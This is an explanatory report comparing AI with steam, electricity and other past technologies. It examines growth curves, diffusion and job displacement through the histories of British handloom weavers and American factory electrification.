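# Comparing AI with earlier technologies: industrialisation, automation and the shape of growth

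## Three questions behind comparisons of AI with earlier technologies

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does mental work, such as writing, programming or reading medical scans. Economists, historians and the heads of AI companies compare it with earlier technologies, including the steam engine, electric power and the computer, to judge how fast it will advance and how much change it will bring, but they reach opposite conclusions.

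One side expects the effects of AI to take decades, as those of steam and electricity did. *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change* (Vickers and Ziebarth, 2019) examines three technological revolutions since 1770 and finds that a breakthrough takes decades to affect a whole economy. The benefits come only after people have made other investments to go with it, such as roads for the car or rearranged shop floors for the electric motor. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) recounts the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that the economy gained from steam only after 1830. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will also come gradually, even if its capabilities keep advancing fast.

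The other side thinks that AI is growing faster than any earlier technology. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, estimated that AI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, over a decade instead of a century. He added that this was probably an underestimate. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that if exponential progress continues, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes this argument along with his caveat that the continuation "is not certain". People on this side often add that AI replaces thinking, whereas earlier machines replaced physical labour, so displaced workers may have no other kind of work to move into.

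Lambert (2026) takes an intermediate position in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* He accepts the comparison with the Industrial Revolution in scale, but thinks the change is less than five years old and could take a century.

Much of this dispute mixes up three questions. The first is what shape the growth of capability has, where capability means what a technology can do under test, whether or not anyone uses it. The second is how fast the technology spreads through firms, households and countries, which economists call diffusion. The third is which human work it replaces. Amodei's argument is about capability. The evidence on steam is mostly about diffusion, so it could be entirely sound without undermining his argument. The contrast between muscle and thinking is about work, and it doesn't include a timeline. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that he is astounded when economists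 respond to AI by asking where it is in gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of an economy. But GDP measures what people produce with a technology, which can differ for a long time from what the technology can do in a laboratory.

The cash machine shows how far the answers can come apart. Over four decades the number of cash machines in the United States rose by some 800 per cent, and the number of human bank tellers rose too, by about 20 per cent, according to figures from analysts at J. P. Morgan in the magazine City Journal. The machine was fast in diffusion and slow, at best, in replacing a job. (American employment as a whole grew by more than 20 per cent in that time, so tellers did become a smaller part of the workforce.)

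### Exponential growth and the logistic curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in every period. In symbols, y' = k·y, where y is the quantity, y' is its rate of change and k is a constant. The quantity always takes the same time to double. This doubling time is about 0.69/k, or roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth per year.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, whether slow or fast, although in everyday speech "exponential" means "very fast". Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, puts growth in UK income per head at around 0.07 per cent a year between 1252 and 1652 and around 1.02 per cent a year from 1850 to 1913. Steady growth at either rate is exponential, but income would double in about 990 years at the earlier rate and about 68 years at the later one.

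No physical quantity can keep doubling for ever. The simplest equation for growth that runs into a limit is the logistic equation:

y' = k·y·(1 − y/L)

The speed of growth equals a constant k, times the level already reached, y, times the fraction of the ceiling L that is still free. While y is small next to L, that fraction (the bracket in the equation) is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential. As y approaches L, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. The constant k is the initial growth rate, which would continue if there were no ceiling. The result is an S-curve, also called a sigmoid.

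A logistic curve stops speeding up and starts slowing down at its inflection point, which lies at half the ceiling. This is because the product y·(1 − y/L) in its equation is zero when y is zero or L, and largest exactly midway between them. The table follows a curve with a ceiling of 100 and a k of 0.69 per year, which gives a doubling time of one year at the start. The rates are instantaneous and continuously compounded.

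| Level reached (ceiling = 100) | Growth rate, per cent a year | Units added per year at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 62 | 6.2 |
| 25 | 52 | 13.0 |
| 50 | 35 | 17.3 |
| 75 | 17 | 13.0 |
| 90 | 7 | 6.2 |
| 99 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The percentage growth rate falls from the very beginning, while the units added per year keep rising until the halfway mark. Two people looking at the same stretch of the curve can therefore disagree about whether growth is accelerating, because one watches absolute gains and the other watches percentages. The ceiling has little effect at the bottom of the curve. Going from 1 to 10 takes about 3.5 years here and 3.3 years on a pure exponential, so early data do not reveal a ceiling.

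The logistic is only one kind of S-curve, and others are lopsided. The Gompertz curve, which demographers and biologists use, has its inflection point at about 37 per cent of the ceiling. So even an observer who is sure that growth has just peaked cannot estimate the ceiling by doubling the present level without some reason to think the curve is logistic.

### Capability curves and adoption curves

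People often say "everything follows an S-curve" about both capability and adoption. A capability curve plots performance, such as the speed of an aircraft or the length of task an AI system can complete. An adoption curve plots users, usually as a share of all households or firms.

For adoption, the remark is almost true by definition, because a share cannot exceed 100 per cent. The logistic form also has a plausible mechanism. If people take up a technology after meeting others who already use it, the number of newcomers depends on both how many users there are (the y in the equation) and how many people have yet to adopt it (the bracket). Self-reported use of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, reached 62 per cent for work or private purposes in May 2026, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*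 That share cannot double again, but this is not evidence about whether the capability of the systems can double, or double ten times.

Capability has no such built-in maximum. If its curve flattens, L represents a specific limit, perhaps a physical one or the point at which further improvement costs more than buyers will pay. Anyone who predicts an S-curve of capability needs to explain what that limit is. Test scores can mislead here, because a test with a maximum score of 100 per cent forces any curve of scores to flatten, even if the systems keep improving.

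Adoption curves depend on what counts as use. The same Stanford page reports that nearly 90 per cent of generative AI users use it every week, but only a quarter use it every day. Daily users would then be about 15 or 16 per cent of everyone, a quarter of the headline figure.

The two kinds of curve also affect each other. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, and it pumped water out of mines. The newsletter Roots of Progress describes a hypothetical observer of that year who concludes that engines will one day power factories, ships and carriages. This observer would have been right, but the transition was still incomplete two centuries later. The delay was due partly to diffusion and partly to capability, since steam could not raise living standards widely until engineers had developed high-pressure engines, as Vickers and Ziebarth note. A slow overall effect is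 therefore weak evidence about either curve on its own.

### General-purpose technologies, tasks and jobs

Steam is the usual first example of a general-purpose technology. The standard definition, given by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg in 1995, is a technology that many sectors use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in those sectors. Kishtainy contrasts it with a better bread oven, which makes only bakers more productive. The further inventions account for the great size of the eventual effect and, because people have to make them first, for much of the delay before it.

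Kishtainy thinks AI is probably a general-purpose technology, and Hassabis calls it "maybe *the* general purpose technology", so their dispute can't be settled by classifying it as one. The classification is a reason to expect large effects after a delay, but it doesn't indicate how long the delay will be. Delays may also have been getting shorter. Kishtainy judges that productivity gains from computers and communications technology were unprecedentedly fast compared with those from steam. He expects the gains from AI to come faster than those from earlier general-purpose technologies, though perhaps without the spectacular growth that enthusiasts predict.

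For the question of which work a technology replaces, the unit matters. A job is a bundle of tasks, and machines usually take over tasks before they take over whole jobs. The cash machine took over the handing out of money and left tellers with the rest of their work. Amodei has described the consequence with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, according to Fortune (2026). If a machine does a fraction p of the work and does it s times faster than before, the job as a whole speeds up by a factor of

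1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does nine tenths of a job instantly, the whole job goes only ten times faster, because the remaining tenth still takes a person as long as before. If AI does 99 per cent, the limit is a hundred times faster. The human part of the work, and with it the person's job, disappears only when AI does all of the work.

Employment in the meantime depends on how much demand grows. If each worker produces ten times as much, the number of workers stays the same if customers also want ten times as much, but falls to a tenth if they want no more than before. Amodei also invoked the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that efficiency tends to expand demand, which points towards the first outcome. But Fortune also cites his caveat that AI is moving faster than past technologies, so new demand may arrive too late for the people who lose their work first.

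A job can also gain tasks. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose work Kishtainy summarises, distinguish a displacement effect, in which machines take over existing tasks, from a reinstatement effect, in which technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines. Reinstatement created work for telephone operators and software designers. The contrast between muscle and thinking matters here because if AI could learn each new task as soon as it appeared, reinstatement would fail, and the long record of new jobs replacing old ones would be a poor guide. Kishtainy takes this possibility seriously but doubts that it is near. He cites tests by the economist William Nordhaus for an approaching "singularity", meaning unbounded growth in productivity, and reports that most of the conditions are far from being met, since much of the economy consists of physical work such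 as cutting hair. This reasoning depends on machines remaining bad at physical work.

### What an analogy can establish

A historical case shows what happened once, under conditions that are more or less well known, so it can refute a claim that something is impossible. For example, growth in the United Kingdom accelerated about fifteenfold between the late Middle Ages and the nineteenth century, which shows that large accelerations can happen.

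A historical pattern supports a forecast about AI only if the causes that produced it operate again, which has to be checked. Clancy checks this for the fifteenfold acceleration in growth and is not convinced that it is a precedent for a tenfold one today. At the outset of the Industrial Revolution, long-run average growth was so low that single years with ten times the average were relatively common. Such years are much rarer today, so a tenfold rise would be a bigger break with experience now than it would have been then.

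The same check applies to the delay of steam. Steam was delayed partly because the sectors that first used it were small and because workers had to move into factories. Firms that adopt AI also have to reorganise, so the second cause still seems to apply. But AI reaches its users faster than steam engines did. Hassabis points out that almost anyone can use something close to the best models within months of the laboratories having them. The analogy therefore supports expecting some delay much better than it supports expecting a delay of a century. It may not support expecting any delay in deliberate harm, since Kapoor and Narayanan grant in *AI as Normal Technology* that an attacker need not wait for organisations to slowly adopt AI.

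Many published analogies skip this step and rely on resemblance. City Journal rejects railways as a model for AI because AI is not a means of transport, and electricity because AI consumes energy rather than producing it. It chooses the chemical industry, which also combined basic elements by rules into new products for every sector. These similarities have little to do with speed, even if they are real. A railway boom can be useful for understanding how investors behave but useless for predicting the future of office work.

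Brianna Rosen, a technology policy researcher at Oxford, goes further and argues that past revolutions are poor guides to the speed and scale of AI. Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before* argues that the familiar comparisons give a false sense of security, and they certainly can. Vickers and Ziebarth, however, observe a strong tendency to treat every technological revolution as unique because each brings changes that nobody foresaw. The familiar examples are also biased towards success. People remember steam and electricity because they succeeded, so famous technologies cannot show how often promising ones achieve little.

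The rest of this report draws on nine cases. Six come from the history of machines and economies: spinning and weaving in Britain from 1770 to 1850; electric motors in American factories from 1880 to 1930; the replacement of horses by engines between 1900 and 1960; the work of telephone operators, clerks and human calculators; the growth curves of computer chips, aircraft and solar power; and the Industrial Revolution as a change in the rate of economic growth. The other three come from AI itself: the length of task that AI systems can complete, the spread of generative AI since 2022, and the employment of programmers and other office workers since 2023. Not every case bears equally on all three questions. Weaving, for example, is mainly useful for studying the replacement of work, and aircraft for studying the ceiling of a capability curve.

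## Spinning and weaving in Britain, 1770 to 1850

Making cotton cloth takes two main steps. Spinners twist raw cotton into yarn, and weavers interlace the yarn into cloth. In Britain, machines took over spinning from the 1770s and weaving mostly after 1820. In between, hand weavers first prospered and then fell into poverty, and economists who write about AI and jobs often cite them as a precedent. The cotton industry grew from about 1 per cent of British GDP in the early 1780s to 7 or 8 per cent in 1811–1813, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024).

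### From the hand wheel to the mule

A spinner at a hand wheel drew out and twisted a loose rope of cotton, then stopped to wind the finished length onto a single spindle. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, invented in the mid-1760s, repeated these movements on many spindles at once. Richard Arkwright's water frame, from later in the same decade, drew, twisted and wound without stopping. Its tightly twisted yarn suited the warp (the lengthwise threads of a cloth). Samuel Crompton's mule, from about 1779, again alternated between spinning and winding. Its carriage moved out to stretch and twist the yarn, then moved back in to wind it. The mule could spin coarse or fine yarn for either the warp or the weft (the crosswise threads).

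*After the great inventions* (Maw, Solar and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much each machine added to a worker's daily output, measured in hanks of 840 yards. A woman at a hand wheel spun about 8 hanks a day. A worker on an early jenny spun about 26, on an early mule 40 and on an early water frame 51. This jenny had sixteen spindles to the hand wheel's one, but it only tripled output. Machines were less dexterous than a spinner's fingers, so threads broke more often and the spinner had to stop to mend them. No early machine produced more than a quarter as much yarn per spindle as the hand wheel.

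The better machines spread quickly. Contemporary estimates put the mule's share of machine spindles at 1 per cent in 1784, 29 per cent in 1789 and 90 per cent in 1811. Crompton compiled the last figure himself while seeking compensation from Parliament, so it may be too high. But Maw and colleagues also collected 1,465 newspaper advertisements for spinning machinery, in which the mule had overtaken the jenny by the early 1790s, little more than a decade after Crompton made the mule public.

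### How quickly spinning improved

The best-known figures for spinning productivity are the hours of work needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton. Acemoglu and Johnson take theirs from the historian S. D. Chapman: more than 50,000 hours by hand in the early eighteenth century, 2,000 with the mule in 1780, 1,000 around 1790 and 300 around 1795, when mills began to apply power to the mule. Harold Catling, a historian of the mule, estimated that the time fell by 93 per cent between 1780 and 1825, which leaves about 140 hours. On these figures, productivity doubled every 5.5 years between 1780 and 1795 and every 27 years from then until 1825, so growth seems to have slowed abruptly.

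Much of the abruptness comes from the choice of yarn. Catling's hours, which agree with Chapman's for hand spinning and for 1780, are for a very fine grade that nobody in Britain spun before the mule, so he had to take his hand-spinning rate from Indian workers. Maw and colleagues followed a more ordinary grade of mule yarn, and also calculated the weight of yarn per worker with cotton preparers included. The doubling times in the table are calculated from their figures and the hours above, using mid-decade dates where the sources give only a decade.

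| Measure | Period | Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per 100 lb, very fine yarn | 1780–1795 | 2,000 to 300 | 5.5 years |
| Hours per 100 lb, very fine yarn | 1795–1825 | 300 to about 140 | 27 years |
| Hanks per mule worker per day | 1779–1790s | 40 to 141 | about 9 years |
| Hanks per mule worker per day | 1790s–early 1830s | 141 to 828 | 14–15 years |
| Pounds of yarn per worker per year | late 1780s–1817 | 223 to 894 | 14–15 years |
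| Pounds of yarn per worker per year | 1817–1850 | 894 to 2,919 | about 19 years |

Percentage growth still slowed on every measure, though only gently on the two broader ones. Absolute growth sped up, with a mule worker's daily output rising by about 6 hanks a year up to the mid-1790s and by about 19 hanks a year over the following decades. Slowing percentage growth combined with rising absolute growth is the pattern of the lower half of a logistic curve. Percentage growth continued to slow after that. Output per mule worker rose almost fourfold between about 1835 and 1910, a doubling time of about 38 years.

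Extrapolating from the 1790s could have produced forecasts that were far too optimistic or far too pessimistic. If the 5.5-year doubling had continued from 1795, spinning 100 pounds of fine yarn would have taken about 7 hours in 1825, a twentieth of the actual time. But a forecaster who assumed that the great inventions were over would have missed a nearly sixfold gain in output per worker on the mule. No single famous invention produced that gain, which was the product of three smaller ones: the average mule came to carry 76 per cent more spindles, each worker tended 39 per cent more mules, and each spindle turned out 140 per cent more yarn, mainly because the machines ran faster.

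All these figures describe typical machines in use, so they reflect both what the technology could do and how widely it had spread. In 1807, buyers could find mules with over 400 spindles, but the average mule advertised had about half as many.

### The weavers' good years

Weavers still had to turn the cheap yarn into cloth by hand. Weaving was easy to learn, cost little to start and could be done at home, and many people took it up, including many former spinners. The number of handloom weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806. According to later accounts, a weaver could earn 40 shillings for a four-day week between about 1780 and 1800.

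Workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779 but made no further attempts to stop them. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, thought this was because expanding trade, especially weaving, soon absorbed anyone the machines displaced. That was not true of all spinners. *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?* (Sarah O'Connor, Financial Times, 2026) cites research by Benjamin Schneider on the hand-spinners, most of them women. Hand-spinning had employed nearly one in six women and children, and it disappeared in a little over fifty years. The new jobs often went to other people, and many of the women found only seasonal farm work or, in some cases, no work at all.

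### The power loom and the collapse of handloom weaving

Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but it took engineers decades to make the machine clearly better than a person. In the first decade of the nineteenth century it was barely faster than a handloom. By the mid-1820s it was up to seven and a half times as fast, and one boy minding two looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home. Mills then bought it in large numbers. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 in 1833.

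The weavers' pay had collapsed earlier. Acemoglu and Johnson report, from wage series that the statistician George Henry Wood compiled in 1910, that a handloom weaver's average weekly earnings fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820. Cotton factory workers earned about 120 pence throughout. Prices were somewhat higher in 1820 than in 1806, so weavers lost more than half their purchasing power in fourteen years. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated that a weaver's weekly income could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds in 1818–1825, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The weavers petitioning the committee had reason to exaggerate, but employers' piece rates and the testimony of unsympathetic observers also indicate that weavers' incomes fell.

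The power loom can't have started the decline in handloom weavers' wages, though the usual account attributes all of it to the machine. *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, a summary of the research by the same MIT group, the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, says the power loom spread throughout Britain between 1800 and 1820 and wages collapsed as a result. But piece rates for muslin at Bolton were falling soon after 1800, when practically all weaving was still done by hand, and in 1820 there was one power loom for every seventeen handloom weavers. Crowding more likely started the decline, since anyone could enter the trade and it had 240,000 people in it by 1820, more than twice as many as in 1788. The power loom may well have mattered by the late 1810s, because a few low-cost producers can lower the price of cloth for everyone, and it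 then made recovery impossible.

Handloom weavers' pay fell before their numbers did, so employment figures were almost no use as a warning. Average pay had dropped to 75 pence a week by 1830, but there were still 240,000 handloom weavers in 1831. The number then fell to 135,000 in 1839 and 40,000 in 1850. Historians disagree about why so many stayed. David Landes thought weavers refused to give up their independence for factory discipline, even at better pay. Acemoglu and Johnson agree that this was part of the reason but think the lack of alternatives mattered more. Machines already did much of the spinning, no other industry nearby was booming, and factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820. Mills could also fill those jobs with women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control than experienced men.

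Some textile workers fought the machines. The Luddites began in 1811 by breaking stocking frames in Nottinghamshire, and in 1812 crowds in Lancashire attacked mills that had power looms. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital offence that year. Going by the count for 1813, Britain then had one power loom for roughly ninety handloom weavers, so the attackers were reacting to a machine that had yet to replace many of them. Later protests turned to political reform. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand it, weavers prominent among the discontented, and cavalry charged the crowd. Up to 18 people died in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre, according to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*

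### Ricardo on machinery

David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, at first denied that machinery could reduce the demand for labour. He rejected the writer John Barton's argument that it could in 1817, and told the House of Commons in 1819 that it did not. In 1821 he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* and announced that his opinions had changed considerably. He now wrote that the same cause that raised a country's net revenue could make part of its population redundant and leave labourers worse off. In a letter that June he went further, writing that if machinery could do all the work that labour did, there would be no demand for labour.

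Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress changed Ricardo's mind, though the evidence is circumstantial. He sat on a committee on poor relief from 1819 and must have known about the protests, but nobody has found a document in which he gives this as his reason. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and his co-authors give the new chapter a milder reading, in which Ricardo still expected higher productivity to raise the demand for labour in the long run.

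The theory behind Ricardo's chapter has held up better than his earlier optimism. Average productivity is total output divided by the number of workers. An employer deciding whether to hire looks at marginal productivity, which is what one more worker would add. The two often rise together, but a machine that takes over a task can raise average productivity without raising marginal productivity. If a shed of power looms needs ten people to tend it, output per worker is very high, but an eleventh worker would add almost nothing.

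For workers to gain, something must therefore offset the tasks they lose, and Acemoglu and Johnson name two possibilities. One is that automation makes a product so much cheaper that the remaining human tasks, or neighbouring trades, need more people. The other, which they regard as the more powerful remedy, is the reinstatement effect, in which new tasks arise for workers. Spinning machines offset the lost tasks in the first way, by creating work for weavers. Power looms brought neither kind of offset. The neighbouring trade, spinning, was already mechanised, and clothing took up so little of a household's budget that cheaper cloth left people with little extra to spend elsewhere. New tasks came in large numbers with the railways from the 1830s and became widespread only after about 1850.

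They add a political condition from the historian E. P. Thompson. Even where a technology raises demand for labour, employers may keep most of the gain if workers cannot bargain. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and the law prevented workers from bargaining collectively.

### Engels' pause

Historians also disagree about whether British workers as a whole, not just weavers, had to wait decades for their share of industrial growth, a dispute that relies on national averages. Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners, and the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) named the period after him in *Engels' pause*. By his figures, output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90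 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

Allen attributes the pause in wage growth to a shortage of capital. New techniques made machines and buildings more valuable, so the rate of profit rose from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. Meanwhile, labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent to about half. Owners saved part of their profits and invested it, and once the stock of capital had caught up with what the technology required, wages rose along with productivity. On this account, the pause was part of how industrial growth worked, and a similar technology might cause another.

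The most damaging reply comes from Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*. He recalculates the 46 per cent as 39, and points out that Allen's own index of living costs gives a wage gain of 18 per cent instead of 12. This cuts the gap from 34 percentage points to 21. His main objection is to the prices used to adjust wages. Adjusting for the cost of what workers buy measures their standard of living, but finding labour's share of national income requires adjusting for the prices of what the economy produces. The two sets of prices diverged in these years because exports such as cotton cloth were getting cheaper fast. Adjusted for output prices, wages in 1850 were 65 per cent above their 1780 level, and output per worker was 54 per cent above. Labour's share was 56 per cent in 1800 and 60 per cent in 1860. The share of profits did rise, but at the expense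 of landowners. Crafts concludes that economists who want a precedent for AI taking income from workers will have to find one elsewhere.

Allen had partly anticipated this. He repeated his calculation in current prices, so that no price index could distort the result, and labour's share still fell, from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. Crafts has the stronger case about shares because his estimates of national output are newer and more detailed. But living standards depended on what wages could buy, and by his own figures output per worker rose 1.6 times as much as the purchasing power of earnings between 1770 and 1840. There was therefore still a pause in the sense that living standards lagged behind output, though by less than Allen thought, but it is doubtful evidence that machines moved income from workers to owners.

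Other critics look for causes outside the factory. ITIF, an American think tank that campaigns for faster adoption of technology, lists several in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*: the debt from the Napoleonic Wars, a run of bad harvests, and productivity growth below 0.4 per cent a year from 1770 to 1830, which left little new output for anyone to capture. It also cites an article in the *Economic History Review* that found larger material gains after 1820 than even optimists had claimed. Allen considered war and harvests but set them aside because his model reproduces the pause without them. That shows they weren't needed to produce a pause, but they may still have had an effect. Population also matters, having grown three times as fast between 1770 and 1820 as in the previous seventy years. Crafts calculates that in earlier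 centuries such growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter, but this time they rose by 12 per cent.

O'Connor doubts that any of these series can settle the matter. She argues in the Financial Times that the data are patchy, and that there is little reason to expect wages today to follow the same path because Britain then had no universal suffrage, legal trade unions or welfare state. The estimates support her first point. Crafts mentions two recent alternatives, which put the rise in real earnings between 1780 and 1840 at 35 and 46.5 per cent. On the higher estimate, wages grew faster than output and there was no pause. Defenders of the pause answer that some series are better than others. The higher figure comes from the economic historian Gregory Clark, who inferred the price of bread from the price of wheat, although records survive of what shops charged for a standard loaf.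 The criticism is fair, but it means that the size of any national wage stagnation depends heavily on the price of bread. Weavers' pay fell steeply whichever index Acemoglu and Johnson applied.

### What carries over to AI

Who gained depended on the order in which machines arrived. Cheap yarn made weavers scarce for about twenty years, and AI could do the same for people whose work comes just after a step it speeds up, as when faster programming leaves more code to review. The weavers' experience suggests that how long such an advantage lasts depends on how easily newcomers can learn the work and how soon a machine can do it. Weaving was easy to learn, so an influx of new weavers probably ended the good years before the power loom became useful. Work that takes years of training would be safer from that kind of competition.

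The second may be greater with AI. Spinning machines did not help inventors build a working power loom, and the forty years between Cartwright's patent and a decisively faster machine gave weavers time, though few could use that time. The economist Anton Korinek told Knowable Magazine that artificial general intelligence, a system with human-level ability across mental work, could perform any cognitive task. Any bottleneck in office work that still needed people would then soon be automated, which is the limiting case in Ricardo's letter. If AI is strong at some tasks and weak at others, the cotton pattern is more likely to hold.

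Weavers' pay fell by more than half while the number of weavers was still rising, so a count of weaving jobs would have been a poor way to notice the harm, as would national averages. Anyone looking for early damage from AI should therefore look at earnings in each occupation, as well as at employment. The damage might be less lasting this time, since office workers today can vote, organise and draw benefits.

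The long wait for general gains is the hardest part of this history to apply to AI. Real wages in Britain began to rise steadily in the mid- or late 1830s, about seventy years after the spinning jenny, but those years included a major war, a population boom and the slow perfecting of the power loom, so they don't measure how long a technology takes to benefit workers. They do show that averages can recover without the people who were hurt recovering. In *Warnings on AI from the Industrial Revolution*, the economist Paul Ormerod describes how the unrest of the 1820s eventually subsided as real wages rose, growth created jobs, and the handloom weavers died off.

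## Electric motors in American factories, 1880 to 1930

Most arguments that AI will take decades to change the economy, including Narayanan and Kapoor's, draw on the history of electric motors in American factories. Manufacturers could buy reliable motors of useful size from 1885, but factory productivity did not surge until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David made this example famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He compared the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity, with the computer, which in 1990 also seemed to be doing little for productivity.

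### Factories built around a shaft

A steam-powered factory usually had a single engine, which turned a long metal shaft under the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion from this line shaft to shorter shafts and from there down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shaft. In buildings of several storeys, belts also ran up through holes in the floors, through which fire could spread. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the system using the reports of engineers who worked with it. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even if most of the machines stood idle. Turning the shafts took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power, and one breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory.

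The first factory owners to install large motors put them where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895 a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, which could now draw power from a dam upriver. Small workshops elsewhere saved money by switching to motors, because small steam engines wasted a lot of fuel. Large steam engines were fairly efficient, so in the early 1890s a big plant usually had no reason to switch. A big plant that did switch kept its machines in the same rows and still lost power to friction in the shafting.

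Some owners then divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement engineers called group drive. For a new mill in Columbia, South Carolina, two manufacturers proposed large motors to turn the usual line shafts. A General Electric salesman proposed seventeen smaller motors mounted on the ceiling, and won the contract in 1893 with the most expensive bid. Group drive let owners switch off departments they weren't using and typically cut coal consumption by 20 to 25 per cent. However, fuel for power made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a finished product, so cutting it by a quarter lowered total costs by less than 1 per cent.

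### A motor on each machine

The large gains came from unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor and the shafts were removed. However, equipping a plant this way usually cost somewhat more than with group drive, and total motor capacity was often five to seven times higher. The machines in a group rarely all needed full power at once, so a shared motor could be fairly small, whereas each separate motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand.

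With a motor on each machine, owners could arrange machines in the order in which a product needed them, so material no longer had to travel back and forth. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that this made single-storey factories practical, and that buildings could be lighter because they no longer had to support heavy shafting. With the belts gone, cranes could move loads overhead. An engineer had predicted in 1895 that this would matter a great deal, because loading and unloading heavy pieces often took longer than cutting them. Motors also held a steadier speed than belts, which slipped, and a failed motor stopped only one machine.

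In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30 per cent or more, with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These manufacturers were early adopters describing their own success, so the typical gain was probably smaller. Even a tenth of the reported gain would have been worth more than the coal they saved.

### How electric power spread

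The table shows Devine's figures for electric motors' share of the power capacity that drove factory machinery, alongside two measures of manufacturing productivity.

| Year | Electric share of capacity | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

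The electric share roughly follows an S-curve, reaching its halfway mark around 1918, but it is a poor guide to how many factories had reorganised. A plant that ran its old shafts from one big motor counted as fully electric, and unit drive later raised the share because it required extra capacity. Nobody collected figures on unit drive. From textbooks, machine designs and engineers' debates, Devine infers that it became the most common form of electric drive only after the First World War. A General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many uses in 1926.

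Part of the delay came from the supply of electricity. In 1909 factories generated their own power for 64 per cent of their motor capacity. By 1919 utilities supplied the power for 57 per cent of it, and their prices had fallen substantially in real terms. Toolmakers were also slow to change, since they had always designed machines to run on belts. In 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 per cent of their products to individual motors.

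David and Wright attribute the slow adoption of unit drive mainly to the old factories. A plant with a working engine and shafts could go on earning money for years, so replacing it early to install unit drive was unprofitable. The good investment climate of the 1920s then allowed firms to build new, fully electric plants.

### The productivity surge of the 1920s

Growth accounting splits output growth into the part that comes from additional labour and capital, each weighted by its share of income, and a remainder. Economists call the remainder total factor productivity and use it as a rough measure of improvements in technology and organisation.

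Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by 0.5 per cent a year between 1899 and 1919 and by 5.3 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929, according to *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001). David and Wright found the acceleration in 13 of 14 major industrial groups. This unusual breadth suggests a common cause and fits the idea of electricity as a general-purpose technology.

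Electricity was only part of that cause. David and Wright compared industries and found that productivity accelerated more where unit drive spread further. Crafts uses their results to attribute 2.4 of the 5.3 percentage points to unit drive. A comparison of whole industries can't rule out that the better-managed ones bought more motors and also improved for other reasons. Data on individual factories would be more convincing, but *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) explains that they are scarce because the original returns of the manufacturing census no longer exist.

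Industrial hourly wages, relative to the general price level, were also 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade before. David and Wright link this rise mainly to the end of mass immigration from Europe. High wages gave employers a reason to reorganise and to keep reliable workers. Henry Ford's assembly-line methods, a separate invention that suited electric power, spread in the same years.

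Workers' experience was very different from that of the handloom weavers. Hours worked in manufacturing fell by only 5 per cent between 1919 and 1929, while output rose by 64 per cent. Unit drive reduced physical tasks such as carrying materials, oiling shafts and tightening belts. Employers increasingly wanted people who could read, calculate and learn one routine after another. However, pay jumped before most of the surge in productivity, so the motor should not be credited with the high wages.

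### David's parallel with the computer

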